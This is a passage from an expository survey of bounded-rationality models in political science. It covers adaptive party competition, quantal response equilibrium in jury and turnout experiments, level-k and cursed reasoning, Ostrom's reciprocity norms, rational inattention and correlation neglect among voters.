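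Bendor and colleagues see the lasting difference between the parties as a strength of their model, because real parties in two-party systems rarely offer identical platforms. But the model makes incumbents too hard to beat. Once the incumbent has reached the median, a challenger can win only by copying that platform and then winning the coin toss among indifferent voters. With 100 platforms and blind search, this happens about once in 200 elections. Real governments lose far more often, perhaps because voters change their minds or judge governments on results, which the model leaves out.

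With several issues, the theorem is weaker and guarantees only that winning platforms end up in the top cycle, the smallest group of platforms that beat everything outside it. The three platforms in the tax and immigration table would form such a group if every other option were much worse. But in a policy space with no unbeatable platform, the top cycle may contain every platform, in which case the theorem rules nothing out. Bendor and his co-authors simulated this case, running 1,000 histories of 1,000 elections for each setting. Winning platforms stayed close to the centre when voters' opinions were nearly balanced and spread out as the imbalance grew. This pattern held even when challengers searched blindly, but it weakened when they searched near their own ideal policies.

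### How much depends on the chosen rules

Bendor and his co-authors note that bounded rationality can take many forms, while a computer needs one exact rule. Trying other settings reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Kollman and colleagues got similar results from three search methods, but small changes to other parts of a model can matter a great deal. Miller and Stadler (1994), in *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting*, found that parties moving in small steps always converge to one point, the average of voters' preferred positions weighted by how strongly voters hold them. When Miller and Stadler changed how voters combine issues, parties could settle at any of several points, or perhaps cycle endlessly.

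The number of parties is another such choice. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and three parties stand at 40, 50 and 60, the outer two get 45 percent each and the middle one gets 10 percent, so it has good reason to move. In recent models with quite different rules, additional parties push platforms apart, but the number of parties at which this starts varies. In *Replicating Electoral Success*, a 2025 model, candidates copy earlier winners and voters are spread evenly. Platforms converge to the centre with two, three or four candidates, but not with five or more. In *A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026), parties maximise votes on a two-issue map and begin to leave the centre when there are three of them.

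In *A Dynamic Model of Party Differentiation under Electoral Competition*, Liu and Lin (2026) assume that people vote only for parties they find acceptable. Under proportional representation, two parties that care only about their share of seats have no incentive to separate. They may separate if they also care about the number of votes, because a party that moves outwards can win over people who would otherwise abstain. With three or more parties, even competition for seats can lead them to separate. Parties with a wide range of internal opinion are less likely to do so.

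The models also disagree about whether more parties are good for voters. Lehrer and Schumacher associate more parties with better representation. According to *A computational model of spatial politics*, more voters then have a party that shares their views, but the resulting government is more extreme than under two parties. Geyer and Mellacher (2024) point out that almost all such models also assume that voters' opinions never change. None of the rules above therefore allows a party to persuade voters instead of searching for them.

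### Do real parties behave like this?

Laver applied his rules to published opinion polls from Ireland. Wright and Sengupta compared their own model, in which two parties follow a Hunter-like rule, with ten years of monthly Gallup polls on support for Democrats and Republicans. Two variants of the model matched the average level of support and the size of its fluctuations. This is weak evidence for the rule, because polls measure support for a party but not why it chose its policies. Economic news or random sampling error could produce similar fluctuations even if neither party changed its policies.

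There is more direct evidence that parties copy success. *Why Dominant Governing Parties Are Cross Nationally Influential* recounts that after Margaret Thatcher's election victories, parties in Denmark, the Netherlands and Ireland hired Saatchi and Saatchi, the advertising agency that had worked for her. Foreign politicians also studied her 1983 promise to privatise state companies. This copying resembles the tournament's parasitic rule, except that a Dutch party cannot take votes from British Conservatives, so it must be copying to learn what voters like. *Exploring the Effects of Party Policy Diffusion on Parties’ Election Strategies* argues that successful foreign parties help a party to locate its own median voter. A fully rational party with limited information might also copy for that reason.

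Parties' moves after an election are a sharper test. In Bendor and his co-authors' model, the winner stays put and the loser moves. A Hunter reacts to its change in votes, so even a winner turns around if its support has shrunk. In Fowler and Smirnov's *Dynamic Parties and Social Turnout* (2005), parties have ideological goals and estimate the median voter's position from past results by Bayesian updating. Both parties then move in the direction of the last winner, and further after a landslide. Their platforms stay apart, so lasting differences between parties don't distinguish this model from the boundedly rational ones.

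Research on party programmes has not clearly favoured any of these predictions. In a 2004 study of eight West European countries from 1976 to 1998, James Adams and colleagues found that parties shifted when public opinion was clearly moving away from them, but found no evidence that parties responded to past election results. This counts against rules in which parties adjust from one election to the next. It counts less against Laver's Hunters, because in his model they adjust continually to current support, which parties can follow in the polls.

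## What happens in a game when players make mistakes or reason only a few steps?

The parties in those simulations react to polls and past results without trying to predict a rival's next move. Jurors, legislators and governments in a crisis often have to predict what others will do, because their own best choice depends on it. The benchmark, the Nash equilibrium, assumes that nobody picks a worse option and that everybody counts on this. Some theorists drop the assumption by letting players make mistakes. Others limit how many steps players think ahead, or what they infer from other people's actions.

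### Better options more often, but not always

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought into game theory the statistical models that economists already used for choices such as taking the bus or the car. In the most common version, the logit, a player chooses option *i* with probability

exp(*λ* × *U*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ the sum of exp(*λ* × *U*) over all her options

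Here *U* is an option's expected pay-off, exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *λ* (lambda) measures how sharply the player responds to differences in pay-off. Suppose a player has two options, one worth 1 and the other 0.5. At *λ* = 0 she ignores pay-offs and picks the better option 50 percent of the time. At *λ* = 2 she picks it 73 percent of the time, and at *λ* = 10, 99 percent.

In a game, each player's expected pay-offs depend on what the others do, and the others also make mistakes. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which each player responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities. As *λ* grows without limit, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

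Suppose rebels can attack one of two towns, East or West, and the army can guard only one. The rebels get 4 for attacking East unguarded, 1 for attacking West unguarded, and nothing for attacking a guarded town. The army gets 1 if it guards the town that is attacked and 0 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, the army guards East 80 percent of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the rebels. The rebels attack each town half the time, because otherwise the army would always guard the more likely target. Oddly, the rebels would still split their attacks evenly if East were worth 40.

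With *λ* = 1, the rebels attack East 72 percent of the time and the army guards it 61 percent of the time. The army does not respond sharply enough to make East unattractive, so the rebels favour it. Even at *λ* = 10, they attack East 57 percent of the time. The economist Jack Ochs found in 1995 that players in laboratory games of this type also lean towards the option that is more valuable to them.

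The players in this model are limited only in that they choose imprecisely. They are still assumed to know exactly how often everyone else errs, which is a demanding assumption. Their "mistakes" may not be mistakes, because the same formula describes fully rational players who each have a small private reason, unseen by the researcher, for preferring one option on a given day. A good fit therefore shows that behaviour is noisy in a particular way, but not that the noise comes from cognitive limits.

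### Juries that must agree

Jury voting provides one of the clearest political tests of the theory. Suppose each of six jurors privately gets a clue about a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each clue is right 70 percent of the time. The jury convicts only if all six vote to convict. A juror whose clue points to innocence should notice that her vote matters only if the other five vote to convict. If they are all voting according to their clues, there are five clues for guilt and only hers for innocence, which makes guilt about 97 percent likely, so she should vote to convict.

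Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer calculated in 1998 what happens if every juror reasons this way. Jurors whose clue points to innocence vote to convict just often enough to make themselves indifferent between the two votes. With these clues, and if both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad, a jury of three convicts an innocent defendant 14 percent of the time, a jury of six 19 percent and a jury of twelve 21 percent. Requiring unanimity is meant to protect the innocent, but it can put them at greater risk, and larger juries increase that risk.

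Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tried this with 48 participants in juries of three or six. The participants drew coloured clues with the same 70 percent accuracy and decided cases under both unanimity and majority rule, sometimes after a non-binding straw vote. Without a straw vote, jurors with an innocent clue voted to convict this often under unanimity:

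| Jury size | Voting by one's own clue | Nash equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 0% | 65% | 48% |

Participants did not always vote with their clues, and they voted against them more often in larger juries, as the theory predicts. But they did not do so often enough to produce the perverse result. At the observed voting rates, a jury of six convicts an innocent defendant about 5 percent of the time under unanimity and about 24 percent under majority rule.

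Quantal response equilibrium predicts this reversal. Mistakes pull voting rates towards one half. A unanimous vote to convict by the other five jurors also becomes less informative, since some of them may have voted that way by accident. Each added juror may vote to acquit by accident, so large unanimous juries rarely convict anyone. This protects the innocent, but six-person juries under unanimity also acquitted 73 percent of guilty defendants, compared with 21 percent under majority rule. A straw vote cut these figures to 44 and 11 percent, as most participants revealed their clues honestly and then followed the majority.

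Nageeb Ali and colleagues repeated the unanimity experiment in 2008 with different software, different participants and juries that stayed together. They found almost the same rates, 35 and 52 percent, with slightly less accurate clues. The result is solid for students judging abstract cases, but they did not have to face a defendant or argue with other jurors.

### Elections with nine, 27 and 51 voters

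It is hard to test in a national election whether people vote more when their vote is more likely to count, because the chance of deciding the result is always tiny. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, therefore held small elections in a laboratory. Each participant belonged to the larger or smaller of two groups and earned 105 points if her group won, 55 if it tied and 5 if it lost. She also learned her own cost of voting, a random number between 0 and 55. The instructions never mentioned voting, so that a sense of civic duty would not affect participants' choices.

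These are the turnout rates, with the Nash predictions beside them:

| Voters | Split | Smaller group, Nash | Smaller group, observed | Larger group, Nash | Larger group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3–6 | 41% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| 9 | 4–5 | 46% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 27 | 9–18 | 27% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 27 | 13–14 | 30% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| 51 | 17–34 | 21% | 33% | 17% | 27% |
| 51 | 25–26 | 24% | 39% | 24% | 36% |

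The fully rational model correctly predicts the direction of nearly all differences in turnout. Turnout is higher in close elections and in the smaller group, and it falls as the electorate grows, except between the close elections with 27 and 51 voters. But the model's predictions of the level of turnout get worse as the electorate grows, because more people vote than it predicts. Quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, accounts for this excess, because most mistakes are votes when the best choice is usually to stay home.

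Earlier experiments by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans also fit this account. In their winner-takes-all elections, turnout fell from about 50 percent at the start to about 25 percent by the twentieth election, as it would if participants made fewer mistakes with practice.

Levine and Palfrey estimated *λ* at 7 and extrapolated to elections with millions of voters. If victory is worth 100 times the average cost of voting, the model predicts a turnout of about 48 percent, close to American levels. With the value of victory set at 1, voting costs 0.01 on average. A single vote has almost no chance of deciding the election, so voting is worse than staying home by about 0.01. This difference is so small that a citizen chooses almost at random, voting with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(7 × 0.01)), or 48 percent.

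This model solves the turnout paradox poorly. As long as voting has a cost, it cannot predict turnout above 50 percent in a huge electorate, and it predicts the same turnout in a landslide as in a dead heat. Citizens who decided by coin toss would also vote or abstain less consistently than the residents of South Bend did. Mistakes explain turnout in laboratory experiments much better than turnout in national elections.

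Other experiments also challenge the laboratory result. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students in Taiwan. Before learning the actual cost of voting, each student named the highest cost they would pay. Turnout was again higher in close elections and in the smaller group. But 59 percent of the smaller group voted in close elections, compared with a Nash prediction of 46 percent. Noise that pulls choices towards one half cannot explain a rise from below one half to above it. Kuo and Wang could match the data by assuming that people get an extra reward, worth about 17 points, from winning as the underdog. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, another laboratory study, participants voted more often when they thought their own side was more likely to win, which goes against the idea that they vote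 in order to be decisive.

A good fit is also less impressive once one sees how many theories can achieve it. Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, added the same kind of noise to four explanations of turnout and fitted each to the Levine–Palfrey elections. Voters might care only about their own pay-off, care about their group's, enjoy voting, or follow the rule that would be best for the group if everyone in it followed the rule. All four reproduced the overall turnout of 37 percent. Merlo and Palfrey then pretended not to know the highest possible cost of voting, which was 0.55 when victory is worth 1, and asked each model to estimate it:

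| What moves voters | Estimated highest cost (true value 0.55) |
|---|---|
| Own pay-off | 0.57 |
| Group's pay-off | 0.59 |
| Enjoyment of voting | 0.84 |
| Best rule for the group | 5.90 |

The last model does so badly that a government using it to raise turnout by ten points would pay each voter eleven times as much as it would using the other models. Yet in a study of Texas referendums on the sale of alcohol, Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin found that a model of this kind described real turnout well, and a later comparison found that it did better than the purely self-interested model. People voting on a local dispute among neighbours may follow group rules that strangers in a computer experiment do not.

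### Reading wars through a game

Quantal response also changed how some political scientists analyse historical data. Researchers on war commonly used logit regression, which estimates how the probability of war varies with factors such as a country's military strength. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) objected that this method leaves out the other side's calculations, and derived the statistical model from the game itself.

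A simple crisis game shows the difference. A challenger can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or make a demand. The defender then either gives in to the demand, which gives the challenger 1, or fights, which gives it −1. The challenger anticipates how likely the defender is to fight and chooses by the logit rule with *λ* = 4.

| Chance that the defender would fight | Chance of a demand | Chance of war |
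|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 10% |
| 40% | 69% | 28% |
| 70% | 17% | 12% |
| 90% | 4% | 4% |

War is most likely when the defender has moderate resolve, since a weak defender gives in and nobody challenges a determined one. A researcher using an ordinary regression that looks for a steady rise or fall would conclude that resolve causes war if most countries in the data had weak resolve, and that it prevents war if most had strong resolve. Signorino generated artificial data from a strategic model and showed that logit led to wrong conclusions, which were sometimes the opposite of the truth, according to Signorino and Yilmaz (2003).

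Noise is essential to the method. In a Nash equilibrium without private information, a challenger that knew the defender would fight would never make the demand, so a single war of this kind would refute the model. With noise, every outcome has some probability, and a researcher can estimate the pay-offs that make the observed history most likely. McKelvey and Palfrey had worked out the version for games played in stages in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) extended the approach to governments that know things their opponents don't and learn about one another over time. The simulations show that ordinary regressions mislead if governments play such games, but they don't show whether governments do.

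### Can the model fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of the kind McKelvey and Palfrey first studied, unless the noise is restricted further. In the earlier example with options worth 1 and 0.5, suppose people choose the worse one 90 percent of the time. The model can fit this if they overestimate its value by 0.6 nine times in ten and underestimate it by 5.4 the tenth time. The errors average zero, so nobody is biased, yet the worse option looks better 90 percent of the time.

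Researchers who use quantal response equilibrium restrict the kinds of errors players can make. The logit formula, for example, always makes the better option the more frequent choice. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a chapter of a book on the theory, sets out four general conditions that limit these errors without fixing an exact formula. Roughly, every option has some chance of being chosen, small changes in pay-offs have small effects on choices, an option is chosen more often as its pay-off rises, and better options are chosen more often than worse ones.

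These conditions imply that the rebels attack East at least half the time. If they attacked West more often, the army would mostly guard West. East, the richer target, would then be less protected, so the rebels would mostly attack East instead. By similar reasoning, the army must guard East between 50 and 80 percent of the time. Only 15 percent of all possible combinations of behaviour fit both predictions, so the data could easily refute the model. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions further by requiring players to treat options, and one another, alike in certain ways.

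Haile and colleagues are right about the general concept, but their result barely weakens the jury and turnout studies, which used the logit form. The flexible part of those studies is the parameter *λ*, which researchers usually estimate from the same data they want to explain.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-*k* models, which grew out of work by Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel in the 1990s, drop the assumption, kept in quantal response, that players' expectations about one another are correct. A level-0 player does something simple, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does.

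Nagel asked the players in each group to guess a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player, who expects the others to guess randomly, picks 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33 and so picks 22. The Nash equilibrium is 0, because at any higher common guess each player would do better by going lower. First guesses averaged about 37 and hardly anyone went below 10, so a player who guessed 0 would have lost.

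Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt ran a committee voting experiment in 1989. The committee voted first between A and C, and then between the winner and B. Three members liked A best, then C, then B. If A won the first vote, it would lose to B by six to three, leaving these members with their worst outcome, so they should have voted for C, which would beat B. In eight sessions, none of the 24 people with these preferences did so the first time. When the same people kept the same preferences for several rounds, the committees always reached the outcome that looking ahead would produce. When preferences were randomly reassigned, far fewer people learned to look ahead, and only if everyone could see everyone's preferences.

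A level-*k* model's predictions depend on an auxiliary assumption about what level 0 does. For the unanimous jury, suppose that level 0 votes by its clue. Level 1 then infers that if its vote is decisive, the other clues must all point to guilt, so it always votes to convict. Level 2 expects the others to convict whatever their clues, so it learns nothing from being decisive and votes by its clue. Level 3, like level 1, always votes to convict. A jury with a mixture of levels would therefore look much like the real ones, except that the share voting to convict despite an innocent clue would be the same in small and large juries. In the experiment, that share rose from 36 percent in small juries to 48 percent in large ones, so the logit model does better here.

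### Missing what other people's choices reveal

In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced cursed equilibrium, which models a different mistake. Cursed players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but they neglect the connection between those actions and what the others know. A fully cursed juror knows that five votes to convict are possible, but she does not treat them as evidence of guilt, so she votes based on her own clue. Partly cursed players give the connection some weight, but too little. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

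In 2014, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested this lapse in an election where each participant voted with two computers. The group had to guess by majority vote whether a ball was red or blue. Participants knew the odds, and they knew that the computers always voted red when the ball was red but could vote either way when it was blue. Even if six balls in ten are red, a participant should always vote blue, because her vote counts only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue.

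Most participants did not see this, and practice did not remove the error. They did much better when they voted after seeing that the computers had split. The arithmetic and the evidence were the same in both cases, so their errors came from having to imagine the split instead of observing it. Doubts about other people's competence or goodwill cannot explain the result, because the other voters were computers with a known rule.

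This is hard to reconcile with the jury experiments, where many people voted against their clues. The jurors may not have reasoned about the decisive case either. They played repeatedly, so someone whose lone vote had acquitted several guilty defendants could learn to convict without working out why. Cursedness alone cannot explain the jurors' votes, because it would lower the share who vote against an innocent clue below the Nash prediction, and in juries of three the share was slightly above it.

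Eyster and Rabin's definition treats a game as if everyone moved once. In 2025, Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey extended it to games with several stages, in which players update their beliefs as they watch one another but still underestimate how much each move reveals. In these games, cursed players can depart from full rationality even when each person's information concerns only her own tastes. The original definition predicts no departure in that case. Their applications include votes taken in sequence, like those of Eckel and Holt's committees.

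### Players who keep promises

Some behaviour looks like error only because the researcher has misjudged the players' goals. In a standard model of a legislature, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money, a majority must approve, and delay shrinks the sum. With five members and a loss of 20 percent for each delay, the proposer should keep 68 percent, give two colleagues 16 percent each and give the others nothing. In laboratory legislatures, proposers take more than the other members but less than the model predicts, partly because colleagues vote down offers that a purely selfish person would accept. Researchers still dispute whether fairness explains all such refusals.

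Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, built a theory of collective action around norms of this kind. She studied shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, which each user has a private reason to overuse. In a 1998 article based on her presidential address to the American Political Science Association, she argued that people facing such dilemmas use rules learned from experience rather than computing equilibria, and that the most useful of these rules are norms of reciprocity. Someone who follows such a norm works out who else is involved and whether they are likely to cooperate, cooperates at first if she trusts them, stops cooperating with those who do not reciprocate, and sometimes punishes them. Trust, reputation and reciprocity then strengthen one another or decline together.

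With James Walker and Roy Gardner, Ostrom had tested people's ability to manage a shared resource in the laboratory. Eight participants repeatedly divided tokens between a private account, which paid 5 per token, and a common one. A common account with *X* tokens paid out 23*X* − *X*²/4 in total, shared in proportion to the tokens each person had put in it. The group does best with 36 tokens in the common account, which earns 324 more than keeping them private. In the Nash equilibrium each person puts in 8, or 64 in all, and the extra gain falls to 128, about 40 percent of the maximum.

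Participants with plenty of tokens and no way to talk did worse than that, earning about 21 percent. When they could talk between rounds, they earned about 73 percent, although their agreements were not binding. If players were fully rational, talking should have changed nothing, because the number of rounds was limited and players could earn more by breaking a promise. The economist David Sally had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from more than 100 experiments on social dilemmas, in which face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by over 45 percentage points on average when people played only once.

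Random mistakes explain part of the cooperation in public-goods experiments. When the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, any mistake is a contribution and looks like generosity, just as voting by mistake in a large election looks like civic duty. Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found in 1997 that error accounted for a good deal of the giving in their experiments. But random mistakes cannot explain why cooperation rises so much when players can talk to each other.

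Ostrom's evidence from real irrigation systems and fisheries is harder to interpret because people there expect to deal with one another indefinitely. Under those conditions, fully rational people can also sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Her theory also needs to predict which groups will come to trust one another. She listed conditions that help, such as small numbers, face-to-face contact and similar interests, but many of them would also help selfish, calculating people cooperate.

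The experiments on punishment distinguish the two views better. When participants could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they used the fines heavily, sometimes against people who had taken little, and earned only about 9 percent of the maximum after the cost of the fines. Groups that had talked and then chosen their own system of fines earned about 90 percent and rarely had to use it.

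## Can limited attention be treated as one more cost in a rational choice?

Many economists think a voter can choose rationally what to read. They treat the effort of searching and thinking as a cost, subtract it from the benefit of a better decision, and look for the best option, as in other rational choice models. On this view, a voter who ignores the party programmes may be doing the best she can, like Downs's uninformed citizen.

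In George Stigler's theory of search, people weigh the benefit of information against the trouble of finding it, such as visiting another shop to compare prices. That trouble explains less now that anyone can download a party's programme for free. The economist Christopher Sims considered the effort of taking information in.

### The price of a bit

In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so much at a time. He measured capacity as the engineer Claude Shannon had for communication lines, usually in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, he hoped that the idea would explain some of the delays in how economies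 respond to events.

In the variant that matters most for politics, a person can learn as much as she likes, but each bit of information has a cost. She chooses how much to learn to maximise her expected gain minus that cost. Suppose a voter thinks two candidates are equally likely to be the better one. Voting for the better one is worth 2 to her, and each bit costs her 1. If she guesses, she is right half the time and gets 1 on average. If she learns enough to be certain, she gets 2 but needs a whole bit, which again leaves 1. She does best by learning enough to be right 80 percent of the time. This takes only 0.28 bits, because a rough impression requires much less information than certainty, and it leaves her with 1.6 − 0.28 = 1.32.

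The odds that she chooses correctly are 2 raised to the ratio of the stake to the price, which here is 2², or 4 to 1. If the stake rises to 3, the odds are 8 to 1, and she is right 89 percent of the time.

This voter optimises and still picks the wrong candidate one time in five. Her choices follow the logit formula of quantal response equilibrium. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that when people choose between distinct options, optimal attention always makes their choices partly random, and that under fairly simple assumptions the randomness takes the logit form. A researcher who finds this pattern in voting data therefore cannot tell whether voters' errors are blunders or the result of optimally limiting their attention.

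### Who pays attention to what

Matějka and Tabellini (2021), in *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, put such voters into an election between two candidates who only want to win. Each candidate aims at a policy, but the details of the final platform differ a little by accident, for example because a property tax acquires an exemption. Voters can guess the aim, but they notice the deviations only if they pay attention. Attention here means the share of a voter's uncertainty about a policy, measured as variance, that her information removes:

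attention = 1 − *c* ÷ (*s*² × *v*)

In this formula, *c* reflects the cost of information, *v* is the variance of the policy around its expected value, and *s* is the voter's stake, or how much a small change in the policy would matter to her. Attention cannot fall below a minimum because everyone hears some news for free.

Voters also like one candidate or the other for reasons unrelated to policy, so pleasing a group a little more wins a few more of its votes instead of all of them, and the median voter has no special power. If everyone were fully informed, both candidates would choose the policy that gives voters the highest total welfare. With inattentive voters, a candidate gains only from people who notice what he offers, so he weights each group in proportion to its attention.

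Suppose three equally large groups want a carbon tax of $0, $10 and $50 a ton, and a voter's loss is the square of the gap between the actual tax and her ideal. With full information, both candidates propose the average, $20. Now make attention costly, and three times as costly for a challenger as for a well-known incumbent:

| Group's ideal tax | Attention to the incumbent | Attention to the challenger |
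|---|---|---|
| $0 | 94% | 85% |
| $10 | 79% | 50% |
| $50 | 97% | 90% |
| **Tax the candidate proposes** | **$20.90** | **$22.30** |

The group that wants $50 watches most closely because it is furthest from the expected policy and, with squared losses, each additional dollar of distance hurts it more. The moderates lose interest fastest when information takes more effort to get. Both candidates therefore lean towards the extreme group. The challenger leans further, so his proposal is further from the one that suits voters best overall, and he is less likely to win. In a crisis, when everyone's stakes rise, visibility matters less and outsiders have a better chance.

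Small groups gain influence for a similar reason. Candidates have little to lose by neglecting them, so policy ends up far from what these groups want, and they pay close attention. Research on the media suggests that large groups gain influence instead, because newspapers and broadcasters that want large audiences cater to them and make information easier for them to get. Matějka and Tabellini accept that theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger.

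Voters in the model also pay little attention to policies they all agree on. If everybody wants the same level of flood protection, each voter expects the candidates to set it about right and has no reason to check. She does check the tax credit for her own group, because everyone else opposes it and so she expects it to be too small. Candidates therefore offer every group special favours, spend too little on the public good, and raise taxes that discourage work or investment. They may tax everyone and then return the money group by group. All the groups would be better off without the favours. Matějka and Tabellini argue that the problem gets worse when voters can get information on each topic separately. Someone who watched the evening news had to sit through the general items, but online she can read only about her own tax credit.

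Matějka and Tabellini tested the prediction that people with extreme views pay more attention to politics. They used the American National Election Studies surveys of 2012 and 2016, in which people's ratings of their own attention to politics averaged 0.61. Those with extreme views on government spending scored 0.10 higher than others, those with extreme views on globalisation 0.06 higher, and those with extreme views on civil rights 0.03 higher. Controlling for party loyalty hardly changed these differences. The pattern fits the model, but following politics closely may also make people more extreme. A referee suggested a harder test, which was to check whether Democrats and Republicans study the opposing candidate's policies more closely than their own candidate's when both are equally easy to learn about. Matějka and Tabellini thought the necessary evidence would be difficult to find.

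The model's results depend heavily on two auxiliary assumptions. The first is that a voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between a policy and the voter's ideal. If the loss grew linearly, voters with extreme ideals would have no special reason to pay attention. The second is that voters gather information as if their own vote decided the election. Matějka and Tabellini justify this by supposing that people want to vote for the right candidate out of duty or to be able to tell others. The model therefore explains how voters divide their attention, but it relies on an assumption about their goals to explain why they pay any.

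In *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (2019), news services filter the news for each voter. Candidates who care only about winning can then take different positions even if both are equally visible. Personalised news does not always drive them further apart, and competition between the services brings them closer. *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation* (2020) examines how voters who choose their own news summaries hold politicians to account.

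### Deciding how much to think

Simon had considered putting a price on search in 1955. He wrote that if we could measure both the rewards and the cost of discovering new options in money, we could work out how persistent a chooser ought to be. He objected that the chooser "does not in general know these costs" and has no fixed weights for comparing different kinds of goals. The house seller who wanted the best possible threshold faced the same difficulty.

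To divide her attention optimally, Matějka and Tabellini's voter must know what each candidate is aiming for, how far he is likely to miss, and how much each deviation would hurt her. The last is especially hard to know in advance, because how much it matters who wins is one of the things she would learn by paying attention. She could investigate the stakes first, but then she has to decide how much effort to put into that, which is another problem of the same kind. This is the regress problem. However many levels of optimising she adds, she has to stop at one she has not optimised.

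The mathematician I. J. Good tried to avoid the paradox that Savage expected to arise from counting the cost of thinking. For the bet on a digit of pi, he imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and reveals only part of what he knows. The bettor can then hold consistent probabilities about the accomplice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bettor was uncertain about the digit, not the accomplice.

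The regress may do little harm in practice if rough answers are good enough. A voter who should aim to be right 80 percent of the time still keeps more than four-fifths of what attention can gain her if she aims for 70 or 90 percent instead. A habit picked up from her parents might get her that close. The danger is a large error about the stakes. If she wrongly believes that the candidates are the same, she gives them no attention and never discovers her mistake.

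Simon did not rule out optimising at a higher level. He thought people might adjust their aspiration levels quite rationally, and he asked theorists to specify which level of the hierarchy they were modelling. Rational inattention models assume that voters absorb facts imperfectly but choose optimally which facts to absorb.

Defenders of such models usually reply that they describe results, not the process that leads to them. Milton Friedman compared the rational actor to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the equations of motion. By this standard, it does not matter that voters don't compute their optimal level of attention, as long as they end up roughly at that level.

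But a billiard player sees at once whether the ball went in. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, note that politics lacks this feedback. A citizen who votes badly does no worse than one who votes well, so she is unlikely to discover her error. The billiard argument is therefore more convincing for a lobbyist who checks every week whether her information was useful than for an ordinary voter.

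The process also matters to anyone who wants to change it. People may understand a chart more easily than a table of the same figures, even though both contain the same number of bits. The theory can explain the difference only by giving the chart a lower cost per bit, which researchers would have to estimate from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

### Counting one source twice

Other theorists still assume that people optimise, but not that they understand their own information. Suppose two organisations endorse the same candidate, and each picks the better candidate 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, they are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time, so when they agree they are right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84 percent. If one merely repeats the other, they are still right only 70 percent of the time. Someone who is 84 percent sure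 in that case has applied Bayes' theorem correctly to a false belief about where her information came from. Economists call this correlation neglect. It resembles the error of cursed players, who miss the link between what other players do and what those players know.

Ortoleva and Snowberg built a theory of political opinion on people's tendency to underestimate how correlated their observations are. Their example is a citizen who judges the national economy by how many of her neighbours are out of work. If a local factory has closed, she learns little more about the country from ten unemployed neighbours than from two. If the errors in her ten observations have a correlation of 0.5, the ten are worth only 1.8 independent observations. If she thinks the correlation is 0.1, she treats them as worth 5.3.

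If her starting opinion counts for as much as one independent observation, she should move 65 percent of the way towards what her neighbourhood suggests, but because she neglects correlation she moves 84 percent. With a hundred neighbours, she should move 66 percent of the way but moves 90 percent. More information makes her more extreme and more certain without making her better informed. In Ortoleva and Snowberg's model, people vote if they are sure enough that one party is better for them, so those who neglect correlation also vote more.

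Ortoleva and Snowberg used a representative online survey of over 3,000 American adults in 2010. Respondents estimated unemployment and inflation rates, both current and a year ahead, and rated their confidence in each answer. Ortoleva and Snowberg removed the part of that confidence that accuracy could explain and treated the rest as overconfidence. The measure ranks people against one another but cannot show that any particular person is overconfident.

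People who were one standard deviation more overconfident held more extreme opinions, by 12 to 28 percent of a standard deviation. They were also 7.5 to 9.5 percentage points more likely to have voted, according to official records, compared with an average turnout of 51 percent. The turnout figures include any effect of overconfidence that works through extremeness. With controls for income, education, age, news use and other characteristics, the direct link to voting was only 1.4 points and was not statistically significant, so the evidence on opinions is firmer than the evidence on turnout.

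The survey also conflicts with a fully Bayesian account, in which people's views should stop spreading apart once they have enough information. Views were more widely spread among respondents who used more kinds of news media. Matějka and Tabellini suggest instead that people with extreme views seek out news because they have more at stake. Ortoleva and Snowberg had a partial answer, because views also spread apart with age, which nobody chooses. However, older people in 2010 had also grown up in a different political era. Rational inattention does not obviously explain why people with extreme views are more confident than their accuracy justifies, though four questions about the economy are a crude measure of what someone knows.

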